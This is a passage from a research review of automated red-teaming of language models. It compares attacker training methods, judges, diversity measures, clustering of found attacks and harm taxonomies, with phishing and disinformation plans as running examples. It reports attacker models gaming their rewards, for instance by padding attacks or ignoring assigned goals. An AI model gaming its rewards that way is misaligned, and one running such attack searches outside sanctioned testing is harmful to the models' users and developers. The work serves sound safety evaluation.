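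Measured success also depended heavily on the judge. In a test with 100 harmful goals from a public benchmark, Llama Guard counted 66 successful attacks covering 41 goals, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8 covering 7 goals. When the researchers applied the grid to cyberattacks, automated judges marked every attack as successful, but a human expert agreed on only 80% to 94% of them, depending on the target.

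The ten risks are:

- violence and hate
- sexual content
- criminal planning
- guns and illegal weapons
- controlled substances
- self-harm
- discrimination
- fraud and scams
- cybercrime and hacking
- terrorism

Phishing fits under fraud or cybercrime. Disinformation has no row, so neither the individual cells nor a count of those containing successful attacks can show whether disinformation attacks succeed. An attack that asks for false claims about an ethnic group might appear under discrimination, but one that asks for a false election date would not fit any row. Samvelyan and colleagues say their undirected search is unlikely to ask for a fake news article about a particular public figure.

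The gap can carry over into training data. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 harmful requests to train a model to reason about safety. They wrote 800 of them with the grid method and took the rest from other collections, which may fill gaps that a grid leaves.

Adding a row for disinformation would be easy, but someone has to think of it. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories and the amount of computing required as limitations of their method. A typical run took about two days on a large computing cluster.

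They also used the attacks to retrain Llama 2. The success rate of attacks held out of the training data fell from 92% to 0.3%, but attacks from a new search against the retrained model succeeded 39% of the time. The held-out attacks came from the same kind of search as the training data and probably resembled it, while the new search could look for attacks that still worked.

### Goals written by a model

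Beutel and colleagues split the task into choosing a goal and finding an attack that achieves it. Their method does not need a fixed grid, because a language model can write as many goals as the operator wants.

For each goal, the model also writes a yes-or-no question for a judge. If the goal is to get instructions for embezzling money, the question is whether the reply explains in detail how to do so. To produce goals for prompt injections, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a few examples and asked for many more. For ordinary harmful requests, they took thousands of attempts that people had written for an earlier study and had a model turn each into a goal and a question.

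The attacker then receives a goal and an example of an attack, and trains by reinforcement learning. Its reward is a product of four parts:

- success, as the judge measures it;
- similarity to the example, which keeps the attacker on its assigned subject;
- difference from its own earlier attempts at the same goal;
- a penalty for long attacks.

The second part applies only to the first attempt at a goal, and the third only to later attempts. Because the parts are multiplied, an attacker that neglects one of them loses most of the reward. The length penalty, however, can at most halve the reward.

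Attacks on different goals can still use the same trick, such as presenting every request as satire. In one version, the researchers therefore measured how much attacks differed in style. They took the embedding of each attack and removed the part that the embeddings of the goals could account for. The remainder should mostly reflect how the attacker asks, and the attacker earns its reward for varying this remainder.

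The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The study predates GPT-Red, OpenAI's newer attacker model. Results for ordinary harmful requests are averages over three runs, each with ten attempts per goal:

| Method | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example in the instructions, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
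| Novelty reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals, one attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals, several attempts in training | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with the reward for new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Both diversity columns show average cosine distances, so higher is better. They cannot be compared with the figures of Lee and colleagues, who used a different embedding model.

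Generated goals clearly reduced repetition. The success column, however, counts replies that are harmful in any way, because it comes from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. Judged by the questions written for each goal, the attackers achieved the assigned goal only 15% of the time with one attempt in training and 3% with several. Most of the time they obtained some other kind of harmful reply.

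This happened because the reward for these requests was the average of the moderation score and the answer to the goal's question, so an attacker could earn half of it while ignoring the goal. Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker often did this. A developer who read the list of goals as a list of what the test had covered would be misled, because the classifier would record a success even if the goal was to obtain a phishing plan and the attacker got an insult instead.

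The problem did not arise with prompt injections, because the goal's question was the only measure of success there. No general classifier could have judged these attacks, since an instruction to add a link can be harmless in one conversation and an attack in another. The trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% without training, and their attacks were nearly as varied as the untrained attacker's.

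This method is the most promising for campaign requests, because the question for each goal could specify what the plan must contain, such as messages assigned to different invented speakers and a schedule for posting them. But the experiment did not include a test of this kind, and the 3% suggests that the answer to the question would have to determine the whole reward, or at least whether any reward is given.

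### Repairing the target during the search

*Active Attacks*, by Yun and colleagues, takes the approach shown on the right-hand side of the invented example. It changes the target rather than how the attacker is rewarded, so that attacks already found stop earning a reward.

1. The attacker trains for 1,000 steps with the GFlowNet method, and the system saves each request whose score reaches a threshold.
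2. The system asks the target to refuse each saved request, and keeps the refusals.
3. It trains the target to give these refusals in future.
4. It resets the attacker to the reference model and clears the attacker's store of earlier attempts.
5. The search starts again on the patched target.

A run has 5,000 steps and four such patches. At the end, the researchers train a new attacker on the requests saved from all the rounds. They also use attacks from all the rounds for a final patch, so that the target does not depend on successive patches, which might undo earlier ones.

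The reset in step 4 matters because, after several hundred rounds of asking for addresses, the attacker hardly ever writes anything else. It would have little to learn from once those requests stopped working. The reference model still writes many kinds of request.

In the invented example, the first patch moves the search from privacy to disinformation. If a second patch also cut disinformation's score to 0.1, phishing would make up about 98% of the requests. Each round is still narrow, and the variety comes from combining the rounds.

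#### Measuring variety by category

Among the older methods, the GFlowNet's printed attacks all concern privacy, and those from the novelty reward all concern computer networks. Attacks from both methods still scored fairly high on the usual measure of variety, the average cosine distance between their embeddings. Asking for a neighbour's address and asking for a tourist's hotel room are both privacy requests, but they differ in wording and somewhat in meaning, and the embeddings reflect that.

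Yun and colleagues therefore introduced categorical distance. Llama Guard 2, the judge in most of their experiments, assigns each request to one of 11 harm categories or marks it as harmless. Two requests have a distance of 0 if they are in the same category and 1 if they are not. The average over all pairs is the chance that two requests picked at random belong to different categories:

categorical distance = 1 − (*p*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *p*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + *p*<sub>12</sub><sup>2</sup>),

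where each *p* is the share of requests in one category.

If each of the three kinds of request in the example had its own category, the distance would be about 0.28 before the patch and 0.23 after it. Pooling equal numbers of requests from the two rounds would raise the distance to 0.56, because the pool would contain many requests about privacy and many about disinformation.

*Active Attacks* had a higher categorical distance than the other methods on all four targets. The attacks printed for the smallest target fall into 6 of the 11 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, specialised advice, privacy, hate and sexual content. Diversity rose with each round until about the fifth, then levelled off.

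Some of this variety comes from the judge's mistakes. The example for specialised advice is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which most people would consider harmless. Another printed attack in that category asks how to keep other people off your network. If the judge wrongly marks an ordinary question as harmful, the attacker earns a reward and the set of attacks appears to cover one more category. The patch then trains the target to refuse such questions.

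#### Success against the other method's patch

To compare the two methods, the researchers patched one copy of each target with attacks from the plain GFlowNet and another with attacks from *Active Attacks*. They then attacked each copy with the other method. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Target | *Active Attacks* against the GFlowNet's patch | GFlowNet against the *Active Attacks* patch |
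|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.80% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.32% | 0.26% |

A patch based on the wider search stops nearly all of the narrower search's attacks, while a patch based on the narrower search fails to stop some of the wider search's attacks. The difference runs in the same direction for every target. This test is better evidence of useful variety than a measure of distance between texts, because it shows that the wider search reaches weaknesses that the narrower search's patch did not fix.

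The size of the gap is less certain. Yun and colleagues divide 31.28 by 0.07 and report an improvement of more than 400 times, but with a denominator that small, a few more failures could change the ratio enormously. The ratio is about 40 for Gemma and doesn't exist for Llama. The 31.28% has a standard deviation of 25.52 points across the three runs, so the GFlowNet's patch must have held up much better in some runs than in others.

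The extra patches increased training time by only about 6%. After training on attacks found on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, nine larger models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters also resisted at least 97% of the test attacks. But the researchers did not run a new search against the larger models, which may have weaknesses that a small model lacks.

The patched small model scored about the same as before on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. None of these tests measures over-refusal, so a model that had learned to refuse anything resembling a question about medicine or network security could do well on all six, and would also resist nearly every attack.

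#### What the judge could not see

Llama Guard 2 supplied both the scores that trained the attacker and the categories that measured the variety of its attacks, so both results can miss the same harms. The classifier has no category for disinformation. A false claim about an election would therefore earn a reward only if the reply also broke another rule, for example by demeaning an ethnic group, and the diversity measure would not count disinformation as a separate kind of harm.

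The category of non-violent crimes includes fraud, theft, drugs, illegal weapons and hacking. An attacker that moved from hacking to phishing would stay within this category, so its categorical distance would not increase. The distance would increase if the attacker moved from hacking to a question about tetanus.

The researchers also ran the method with another judge, HarmAug-Guard, and again found more variety than with the plain GFlowNet, though the only measure of variety they report is cosine distance (0.53 compared with 0.47). The success rate they give for that run, 87.35% with a deviation of 0.15, is identical to the one for a different experiment with the original judge, so one of the two may be a copying error.

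The requests were also short. The attacker could write at most 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the target's reply stopped after 30. That is enough for a refusal or the start of an answer, but not for a plan that coordinates several messages. Even if the attacker had asked for a disinformation campaign, the judge would have seen only the first sentence or two of the reply. The method might find campaign requests with longer replies and a judge that recognised such requests, but these experiments didn't test that.

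### How attackers game measures of diversity

Any measure that an attacker earns a reward for becomes something it can exploit. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could easily increase its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to an attack, which is why they penalised length. The core of the attack could stay the same while the embedding changed. Each common measure has some weakness of this kind:

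| Measure | What it compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Sequences of words | Synonyms make a repeated request look new |
| Cosine distance | Embeddings of whole requests | Padding or a change of detail can raise it |
| Distance in style | Embeddings without the part due to the goal | It ignores the range of harms |
| Filled cells | Chosen combinations of risk and style | One attack, slightly reworded, can fill many cells |
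| Categorical distance | The judge's category labels | Misclassified requests add variety, and different harms in one category add none |

Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker writing at random would have the highest diversity but hardly ever succeed. The success rate and the diversity figure therefore need to be read together, and the diversity figure should cover only the attacks that worked.

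The conflict between success and variety persists in newer systems. In the 2026 study by Zymet and colleagues, described earlier, the setting that put the most emphasis on success found more successful attacks but drew on fewer different requests. Counting different requests is harder to game than measuring distances between texts, because rewording a request does not raise the count. This method works only if the requests come from a fixed pool, as they did in that study, and even then two requests in the pool may be for nearly the same thing.

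None of these measures distinguishes a request for one phishing e-mail from a request for a phishing campaign. Both would go into the same risk category, and their embeddings might be close together. An operator who wanted to test for both could add the distinction as another dimension of Rainbow Teaming's grid, which can have more than two. Samvelyan and colleagues used three for a set of trivia questions. With ten risks, ten styles and a choice between single items and campaigns, the grid would have 200 cells, and the search would have to look for campaign requests in half of them.

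## Building categories by grouping the attacks found

A search can end with thousands of successful attacks, too many for a developer to address one by one. One way to organise them is to have an algorithm cluster attacks with similar texts, then turn the clusters into categories. With this method, nobody has to guess in advance what the attackers will find, but the categories depend on technical choices that have little to do with harm, such as the minimum cluster size.

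### The procedure

1. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
2. Keep the attacks that the judge counts as successful.
3. Turn each text into an embedding.
4. Run a clustering algorithm on the embeddings.
5. Give each cluster a name.
6. Have people read a sample from each cluster, to check both the name and the judge's verdicts.
7. Merge clusters that differ only in detail, and split clusters that mix separate problems.

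Unless repeats are removed first, an attack repeated hundreds of times would look like an important category. Both people and attacker models repeat attacks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people to attack Anthropic's models, and some of them reused a template that asked for an insult beginning with a given letter. Changing the letter or the target of the insult made a new attack in seconds, and most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations. A program can remove such repeats by dropping any attack whose embedding is too close to that of one it has already kept. If the limit is too strict, it will also drop attacks that differ in important ways, since requests for a fake bank alert and a fake pay notice may share most of their words.

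An embedding reflects everything in the text, including the tactic. If half the attacks are written as film scripts, the algorithm may separate film scripts from everything else instead of separating phishing from disinformation. To get harm categories, an operator can embed the goal behind each attack, if there is one, rather than the finished text.

A language model can name the clusters. Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, give the model the most central request in a cluster and then a few more, each time adding the one farthest from the average of those already chosen. This gives the model some of the cluster's variety, but its titles can still mislead. One title is about stealing without getting caught, but the three requests printed under it concern a false online profile for scams, a prank to drive out a colleague,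 and the use of stolen credit cards. A developer looking for fraud could easily overlook that cluster, so people need to read the requests as well as the titles.

### How k-means and HDBSCAN form clusters

The operator of k-means, the algorithm that Perez and colleagues used in 2022, has to choose the number of clusters, *k*. The algorithm then tries to make this total as small as possible:

sum of squared distances from each attack to the centre of its cluster.

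The total falls as *k* rises and reaches zero when every attack has a cluster to itself, so the smallest total does not identify the best *k*. A common rule, the elbow method, is to stop adding clusters when another would reduce the total only slightly. k-means puts every attack in a cluster, however odd the attack is, and can produce different clusters from different starting points.

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, used the elbow method to choose the number of clusters for a small sample of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected. They tried one to ten clusters, settled on four, and read the requests to name them: insults and emotional harm, privacy violation, unlawful activities and intrusions, and physical violence and harm. Their examples include a question about card readers on cash machines and one about preparing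 cocaine. Both would presumably count as unlawful activities, so these categories would not show that a model was vulnerable only to fraud.

The measure of harm also affected which of the four clusters looked weak. Llama 2 7B had an average toxicity score of 0.354 for privacy but only 0.077 for unlawful activities. The scores came from Perspective API, a tool that detects offensive language. A polite set of instructions for a fraud would get a low score, so the 0.077 is weak evidence about whether the model helped with unlawful activities.

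HDBSCAN, which Zymet and colleagues used, works out the number of clusters from the data. In effect, it links every pair of attacks closer than a certain distance, then gradually reduces that distance so that large groups lose links and break up. If both parts of a broken group have at least the minimum cluster size, HDBSCAN treats them as two new clusters. If one part is too small, its members drop out. The algorithm keeps the clusters that persist best as the distance shrinks and leaves the remaining attacks unassigned.

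The minimum cluster size usually matters most. A second setting determines how many close neighbours an attack needs to count as part of a dense area, and raising it leaves more attacks unassigned. An optional third setting merges clusters that are less than a chosen distance apart.

### An invented example

Suppose a search finds twelve successful requests, seven for phishing messages and five for disinformation. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that their embeddings lie on a line, with similar requests close together.

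| Requests | Positions on the line |
|---|---|
| Fake bank alerts | 1, 2, 3 |
| Fake delivery notices | 6, 7, 8 |
| A fake job offer | 13 |
| False stories about an election | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 |

The settings determine whether phishing is one category or several:

| Setting | Clusters |
|---|---|
| k-means, *k* = 2 | All phishing; election stories |
| k-means, *k* = 3 | Bank alerts; delivery notices and the job offer; election stories |
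| k-means, *k* = 4 | Bank alerts; delivery notices; the job offer; election stories |
| HDBSCAN, minimum size 3 | Bank alerts; delivery notices; election stories (job offer unassigned) |
| HDBSCAN, minimum size 4 | All phishing; election stories |

The total that k-means minimises is about 887 for one cluster, 113 for two, 41 for three, 14 for four and 6.5 for five. An operator who uses the elbow method and looks for the sharpest bend would choose two clusters, but could also argue for four.

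HDBSCAN separates the election stories from the phishing requests when the linking distance falls to 7. The job offer drops out at 5, and the bank alerts separate from the delivery notices at 3. With a minimum cluster size of three, the alerts and the notices each form a cluster. With a minimum of four, neither group has enough members, so phishing stays whole and keeps the job offer as an outlying member. (This assumes the lowest value for the neighbour setting.) With a minimum of six, the five election stories cannot form a cluster, so disinformation disappears from the list of categories even though five requests for it succeeded.

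No clustering setting is correct for every purpose. A single phishing category is convenient for reporting whether the target helps with phishing, but separate categories for fake bank alerts and fake delivery notices are more useful if the target refuses to write the alerts but writes the notices. The algorithm has no information about the purpose, so someone has to merge or split the clusters afterwards and record why.

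### What human attackers tried

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. People wrote all of them, which makes them a useful comparison for automated searches. The researchers ran every conversation through a model with 52 billion parameters and averaged the vectors it produced for each conversation's tokens. They then reduced these averages to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar items close together, and drew ellipses by hand around the groups they recognised on the map.

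Some groups were predictable, such as attempts to get discriminatory or offensive replies. One group of 916 attacks sought personal information, and smaller groups concerned animal abuse and subtle ways of getting misinformation. Requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. The map is useful for exploring the data, but its ellipses are not reliable categories. Reducing the vectors to two dimensions distorts the distances between attacks, and another researcher might have drawn the ellipses elsewhere.

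The researchers therefore also had people tag a random sample of 1,000 conversations, half with a model that only had instructions to be harmless and half with one that had safety training. Three reviewers read each conversation, and each could choose up to two of 20 tags. The researchers had based the tags on published lists of harms, the rules that online platforms use for moderation, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. These were the five commonest:

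- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Of these five, the attacks involving non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Reviewers also chose "Other" often, even though the researchers had written the list partly from the same data. Conversations tagged "Other" are worth clustering because they may contain harms the list left out.

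The reviewers also rated how successful each attack was, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale with the attacker's own rating included, 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Disagreement about success affects the categories, because a category of successful attacks can be no clearer than the definition of success. The figures do not measure how consistently the reviewers chose tags.

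The most common tags partly reflect who took part and what they knew. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. The instructions asked for obnoxious, offensive and harmful replies and suggested some topics. Nobody asked the models to write harmful code, though their training data included Python code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that more expert attackers might have done so. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff got offensive replies by having a model play a malevolent character. Neither kind of attack appears among the 38,961 in the dataset, so no clustering method could have found them.

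### Clustering by meaning and success

Clustering only the successful attacks, as in the procedure above, can make a target look weak where it is fairly strong. If 50 phishing requests succeed and 950 similar ones fail, the 50 may still form a neat cluster once the failures are discarded. Kour and colleagues at IBM tried to avoid this problem by grouping attacks by both meaning and success.

The researchers first built AttaQ, a collection of harmful questions from three sources. Some were opening messages from the most successful attacks in Anthropic's data. A language model wrote others from a list of broad concerns, such as deception and substance abuse. For the rest, they took 94 offences from Wikipedia and had the model list about eight actions for each, then write questions about those actions. They then used a classifier to give each question one of seven labels, and corrected the labels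 with a partly automated tool.

The list of offences included crimes that the researchers would not have thought of, but it missed harmful requests that involve no crime. It is also a poor guide to disinformation, much of which is legal. The model refused to write questions about some of the crimes, so questions about the worst crimes may be missing.

The researchers put the questions to five models. Their judge, a model trained on human preferences, gave each reply a score from 0 for harmful to 1 for harmless. They then compared four ways of finding clusters of questions that drew harmful replies:

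- Cluster, then filter: run HDBSCAN on all the questions, and keep the clusters whose median score is low. This can miss a small weak area inside a large safe cluster.
- Filter, then cluster: discard the questions that failed, and run HDBSCAN on the rest.
- Combined distance: add 0.1 × (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>) to the distance between each pair of questions, where *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are the scores of the replies, and run HDBSCAN. Failed attacks move away from everything else, which leaves the successful ones in denser groups.
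- Restricted merging: start with every question on its own and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters, but only if their scores are similar.

The table shows the average score of the five weakest clusters that each method found. A lower number means more harmful replies.

| Target model | Cluster, then filter | Filter, then cluster | Combined distance | Restricted merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
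| MPT 7B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Flan-UL2 20B | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| GPT-NeoXT 20B | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Restricted merging found the weakest clusters for four of the five models. The combined distance did better on Falcon, but it sometimes produced no clusters.

Part of the advantage of restricted merging may come from its rule for similar scores. Two clusters can merge only if this quantity is below 0.01:

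*n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>) × (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of questions in the clusters, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their average scores. (This is a simpler form of the formula in the paper, which uses variances.) Two single questions can merge if their scores differ by less than about 0.14. For two clusters of ten, the averages must be within about 0.045 of each other, and for two clusters of 100, within 0.014. The rule therefore keeps clusters small, and the method did produce many more clusters than the others. The five worst of many small clusters will usually have lower scores than the five worst of a few large ones, even if the method is no better at finding real weaknesses.

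The rule clearly helps with repairs, though. If a target refused the bank alerts in the invented example but wrote the delivery notices, restricted merging would keep the two apart, however similar their wording.

#### Why weak areas cross the labels

Kour and colleagues found that a single weak cluster often contained questions from several of their seven labels. One reason is that many questions involve more than one harm. A request to impersonate someone's bank involves both deception and personal information, but it can have only one label. A target may also respond to a feature that several kinds of request share, such as asking how to avoid getting caught. That phrase recurs in the cluster titles for most of the models.

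The researchers also measured how well the clusters matched the labels, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Restricted merging scored between 0.16 and 0.33. The researchers write that it gave the best match for every model, but their figures for Flan-UL2 show 0.16 for restricted merging and 0.18 for clustering and then filtering. The index is limited evidence of cluster quality, because splitting one label into several clusters lowers it just as mixing labels does. Also, if weak areas cross the labels, a close match isn't a sign of good clusters.

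Scores for the same question were only weakly correlated across models, at 0.26 or less. The clusters where one model is weak are therefore a poor guide to another model's weaknesses, and a developer would have to repeat the analysis for each model.

### Labels by majority vote

A language model can also label each request directly instead of naming clusters. Hossain and colleagues combined each of 125 seed prompts with 912 tactics. They gave six models a list of 14 categories of cyberattack, with some examples, and had each model assign every seed to one category. The category with the most votes became the label for the seed and all 912 requests made from it.

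The researchers describe the agreement as moderate. In most categories, the winning label received three to five of the six votes. For phishing, it received anywhere from one to six.

Dividing the published counts by 912 shows roughly how many seeds each category had, and for how many of them each model voted for the winning label:

| Category | Seeds | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral 7B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 | Tulu 3 |
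|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 72 | 37 | 48 | 39 | 57 | 69 | 71 |
| Social engineering | 11 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Phishing | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The six votes are not independent. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 share a base model, and Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B come from the same company. Both Mistral models voted for the winning label on every social engineering seed, while the two Llama-based models rarely did. On malware, the Llama-based models nearly always voted for the winning label. Gemma 3's vote counted equally, though it has 270 million parameters and the other models have 7 or 8 billion.

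A majority vote among labellers, like one among judges, does not correct errors that the voters share. Suppose five labellers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though every vote is unanimous.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because the categories overlap. Hossain and colleagues define phishing as deception that tricks people into revealing credentials or personal data, and social engineering as manipulation that leads people to act unsafely or reveal confidential information. Most phishing fits both definitions. The example given for social engineering, in which the model poses as bank support and asks for an account number, would fit just as well under phishing. A rule for choosing between the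 two categories might fix this, but more voters would not.

Mistakes also multiply. With about six phishing seeds, one wrong label would misplace 912 requests, or about a sixth of the phishing category.

To check the categories, the researchers ran k-means on the seeds' embeddings, with *k* set to 14 to match the list. They regard the result as support for their categories, partly because keylogging, password cracking and privilege escalation each fell mainly into one cluster. This is some evidence for the keylogging category, which had about five seeds. But password cracking and privilege escalation had one seed each, copied 912 times, so k-means could hardly have split them. Five of the six phishing seeds fell into a cluster with more malware seeds than phishing seeds, and the sixth fell into a different cluster.

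A better check would be to have people label a sample without seeing the models' votes, and to report the models' accuracy for each category. Agreement among the models could still help decide which requests people read first, as long as people also read some of those the models all labeled the same way.

### What clustering cannot find

Clustering can only sort attacks that have been tried. The lack of requests for code in Anthropic's data is an obvious gap, but gaps are harder to notice when a model generates the attacks and nobody knows which kinds it left out. A list of harms written beforehand can reveal some of these gaps, and Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining such a list with categories drawn from the data.

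Clustering also misses a common purpose behind requests with different wording. In the earlier example of a phishing campaign made from harmless-looking requests, the embeddings of the account reminder, the sign-in page and the mailing schedule would probably lie far apart. Changing *k* or the minimum cluster size would not help. If the judge graded each reply separately, the requests would not reach the clustering step at all.

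An operator can avoid some of this by embedding whole conversations, or by attaching the attacker's stated goal to every request that serves it. The three requests could then stay together under "phishing campaign". Requests from real users have no stated goal, so the operator would have to group them by other evidence, such as the account that sent them.

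## Using a fixed list of harms

If a list of harms includes phishing plans and none of the attacks found so far fall under that entry, the operator knows what to try next. But someone has to think of the entries, and a poorly defined entry can hide a weakness as completely as a missing one.

### Where the entries come from

Criminal law is the easiest place to start, since most people agree that a model shouldn't help with crimes. An early list from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks, focused on activities that are illegal in most jurisdictions, according to AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*. The list had thirteen categories of harm, which MLCommons calls hazards, and the trial version of the benchmark tested seven of them. The law is less helpful for disinformation, because a covert political campaign may be legal.

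Company policies, such as the moderation rules Ganguli and colleagues drew on for their tags, fill some of that gap. But those rules deal with what users post in public, so they probably cover insults better than plans people make in private.

In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe HARM, a system whose eight broad categories they took from studies of AI risk and from their own conversations with chatbots. For bias, they reused an existing list of words for social groups, and they had GPT-4 write similar lists for the other seven categories. GPT-4 was good at listing variations on a subject, but it may overlook the same subjects as an attacker model trained on similar text.

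### What a usable entry contains

Two people can agree that fraud is harmful and still disagree about whether a particular reply helps with it. AILuminate, the current MLCommons benchmark, therefore describes both acceptable and unacceptable replies for each of its 12 hazards. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) classes a reply as defamation if it makes a verifiably false and damaging claim about a living person. The same claim about a fictional character, or about someone who died at least 25 years ago, is acceptable. The privacy entry covers replies that contain someone's login details, but a reply that explains how to trick people out of them would fall under nonviolent crimes.

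Some rules apply to every entry. For example, a model may repeat common knowledge, but a reply goes beyond common knowledge if it combines available information into a plan of action. Under this rule, a model asked to help with a campaign could give general advice on choosing an audience, writing a reminder or timing a mailing, but could not assemble that advice into a phishing plan.

Each entry on the list also needs a threshold for what counts as a violation. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer version of the AILuminate standard, which keeps the 12 hazards but scores each reply from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" measures how far the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures how much it helps someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation. A reply that condemns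 phishing but then gives usable instructions scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so it is still a violation.

Nine reviewers applied this standard to 40 replies. Their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. Since a 2 on either scale is enough to decide the verdict, reviewers can reach the same verdict for different reasons. That is acceptable when only a pass or fail is needed, but less so when a developer wants to know what went wrong.

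The hardest part of using a fixed list is deciding what to do when a request fits two entries. AILuminate files each request under one hazard, but its reviewers judge only whether the reply is unacceptable under any hazard on the list. This avoids a lot of argument over categories, but it also means that a failure counted under privacy could be a hateful remark.

No published list has separate entries for campaign requests as such, so here is what two of them might look like:

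| Part of the entry | Phishing plan | Disinformation plan |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A plan to deceive people into handing over passwords or money | A plan to influence the public through false claims or false identities |
| Boundary | The reply coordinates several steps or messages | The same |
| Included | Choice of victims, pretext, messages and schedule | Invented citizens, their posts and a timetable |
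| Excluded | A staff exercise that explains itself after a click and stores no passwords | A party's signed campaign, however one-sided |
| Overlap | If the plan includes malware, file it here and add a second label for hacking | If the posts lead to a page that steals passwords, file it under phishing and add a second label for disinformation |

The overlap rules are arbitrary, and someone could reasonably reverse them. What matters is that everyone who labels attacks uses the same ones.

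### Where existing lists put the two plans

The table compares five lists. Llama Guard 2 is the judge that Yun and colleagues used. AIR is a detailed taxonomy of AI risks that also covers subjects such as data security and workers' rights. Franco's list has 55 subcategories.

| List | Phishing plan | Disinformation plan |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Nonviolent crimes | No entry of its own; parts may count as defamation, hate or specialised advice |
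| Llama Guard 2 | Non-violent crimes | No entry |
| AIR | Fraud | Political entries, such as influencing politics or deterring democratic participation |
| HARM | Crime and illegality | Misinformation and truthfulness, by name at least |
| Franco | Phishing and ransomware, or fraud | Information and politics |

AILuminate's nonviolent crimes hazard includes fraud, theft, drug offences, illegal weapons, threats and hacking. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 requests for this hazard concern phishing. A model that complied with all 40, and with 1% of the rest, would fail about 5% of the time. A model that complied with 5% of requests of every kind would fail equally often. The two models would get the same result for the hazard but need very different repairs.

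The problem is worse in smaller tests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues chose 24 requests for each hazard. Dividing 24 requests equally among the six groups of nonviolent crime that AILuminate names would leave four about financial crime, and possibly none about phishing.

AILuminate would treat disinformation plans less consistently, because it would classify each one by whatever else it contains. A false story about a living politician could count as defamation, and one that demeans an ethnic group could count as hate. The comments about electricity bills that OpenAI traced to China would probably fit no entry, because the deception was about who was posting them.

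Elections appear only under specialised advice, which is a poor place for them. Under this entry, a model may give advice about voting only if it adds a disclaimer, and reviewers are told not to check whether the advice is true. A response with a false polling date would therefore pass if it included a disclaimer.

A category's name can also seem to match a kind of request that the category doesn't test. HARM's misinformation category tests how a model responds to falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Someone can ask for a disinformation plan without expressing any false belief, so a model could correct every conspiracy theory in the test and still write the plan.

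Scoring each kind of harm separately can change which model looks safer. Zhang and colleagues put 24,250 of HARM's questions to six open models and had GPT-3.5 rate the replies, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Of two small models, Llama 2 scored 96.5 for crime and 79.3 for misinformation, while Zephyr scored 65.7 and 84.3. Llama 2 had the higher overall score, 86.9 compared with 75.5, so a developer who saw only the overall scores would not know that Zephyr did better on misinformation.

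### Turning a list into tests

HARM divides each broad category into axes, each axis into buckets and each bucket into descriptors, which are specific words or phrases. The complete list has 71 axes, 274 buckets and 2,255 descriptors. To generate questions:

1. The system looks for descriptors in the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected, and uses the matching attacks as seed prompts. If there is no match, GPT-4 writes some.
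2. It draws several combinations of axis, bucket and descriptor, favouring those that have had few questions so far.
3. It adds the combinations and seed prompts to an instruction written for the category and for one of six ways of asking.
4. GPT-3.5 writes the questions.

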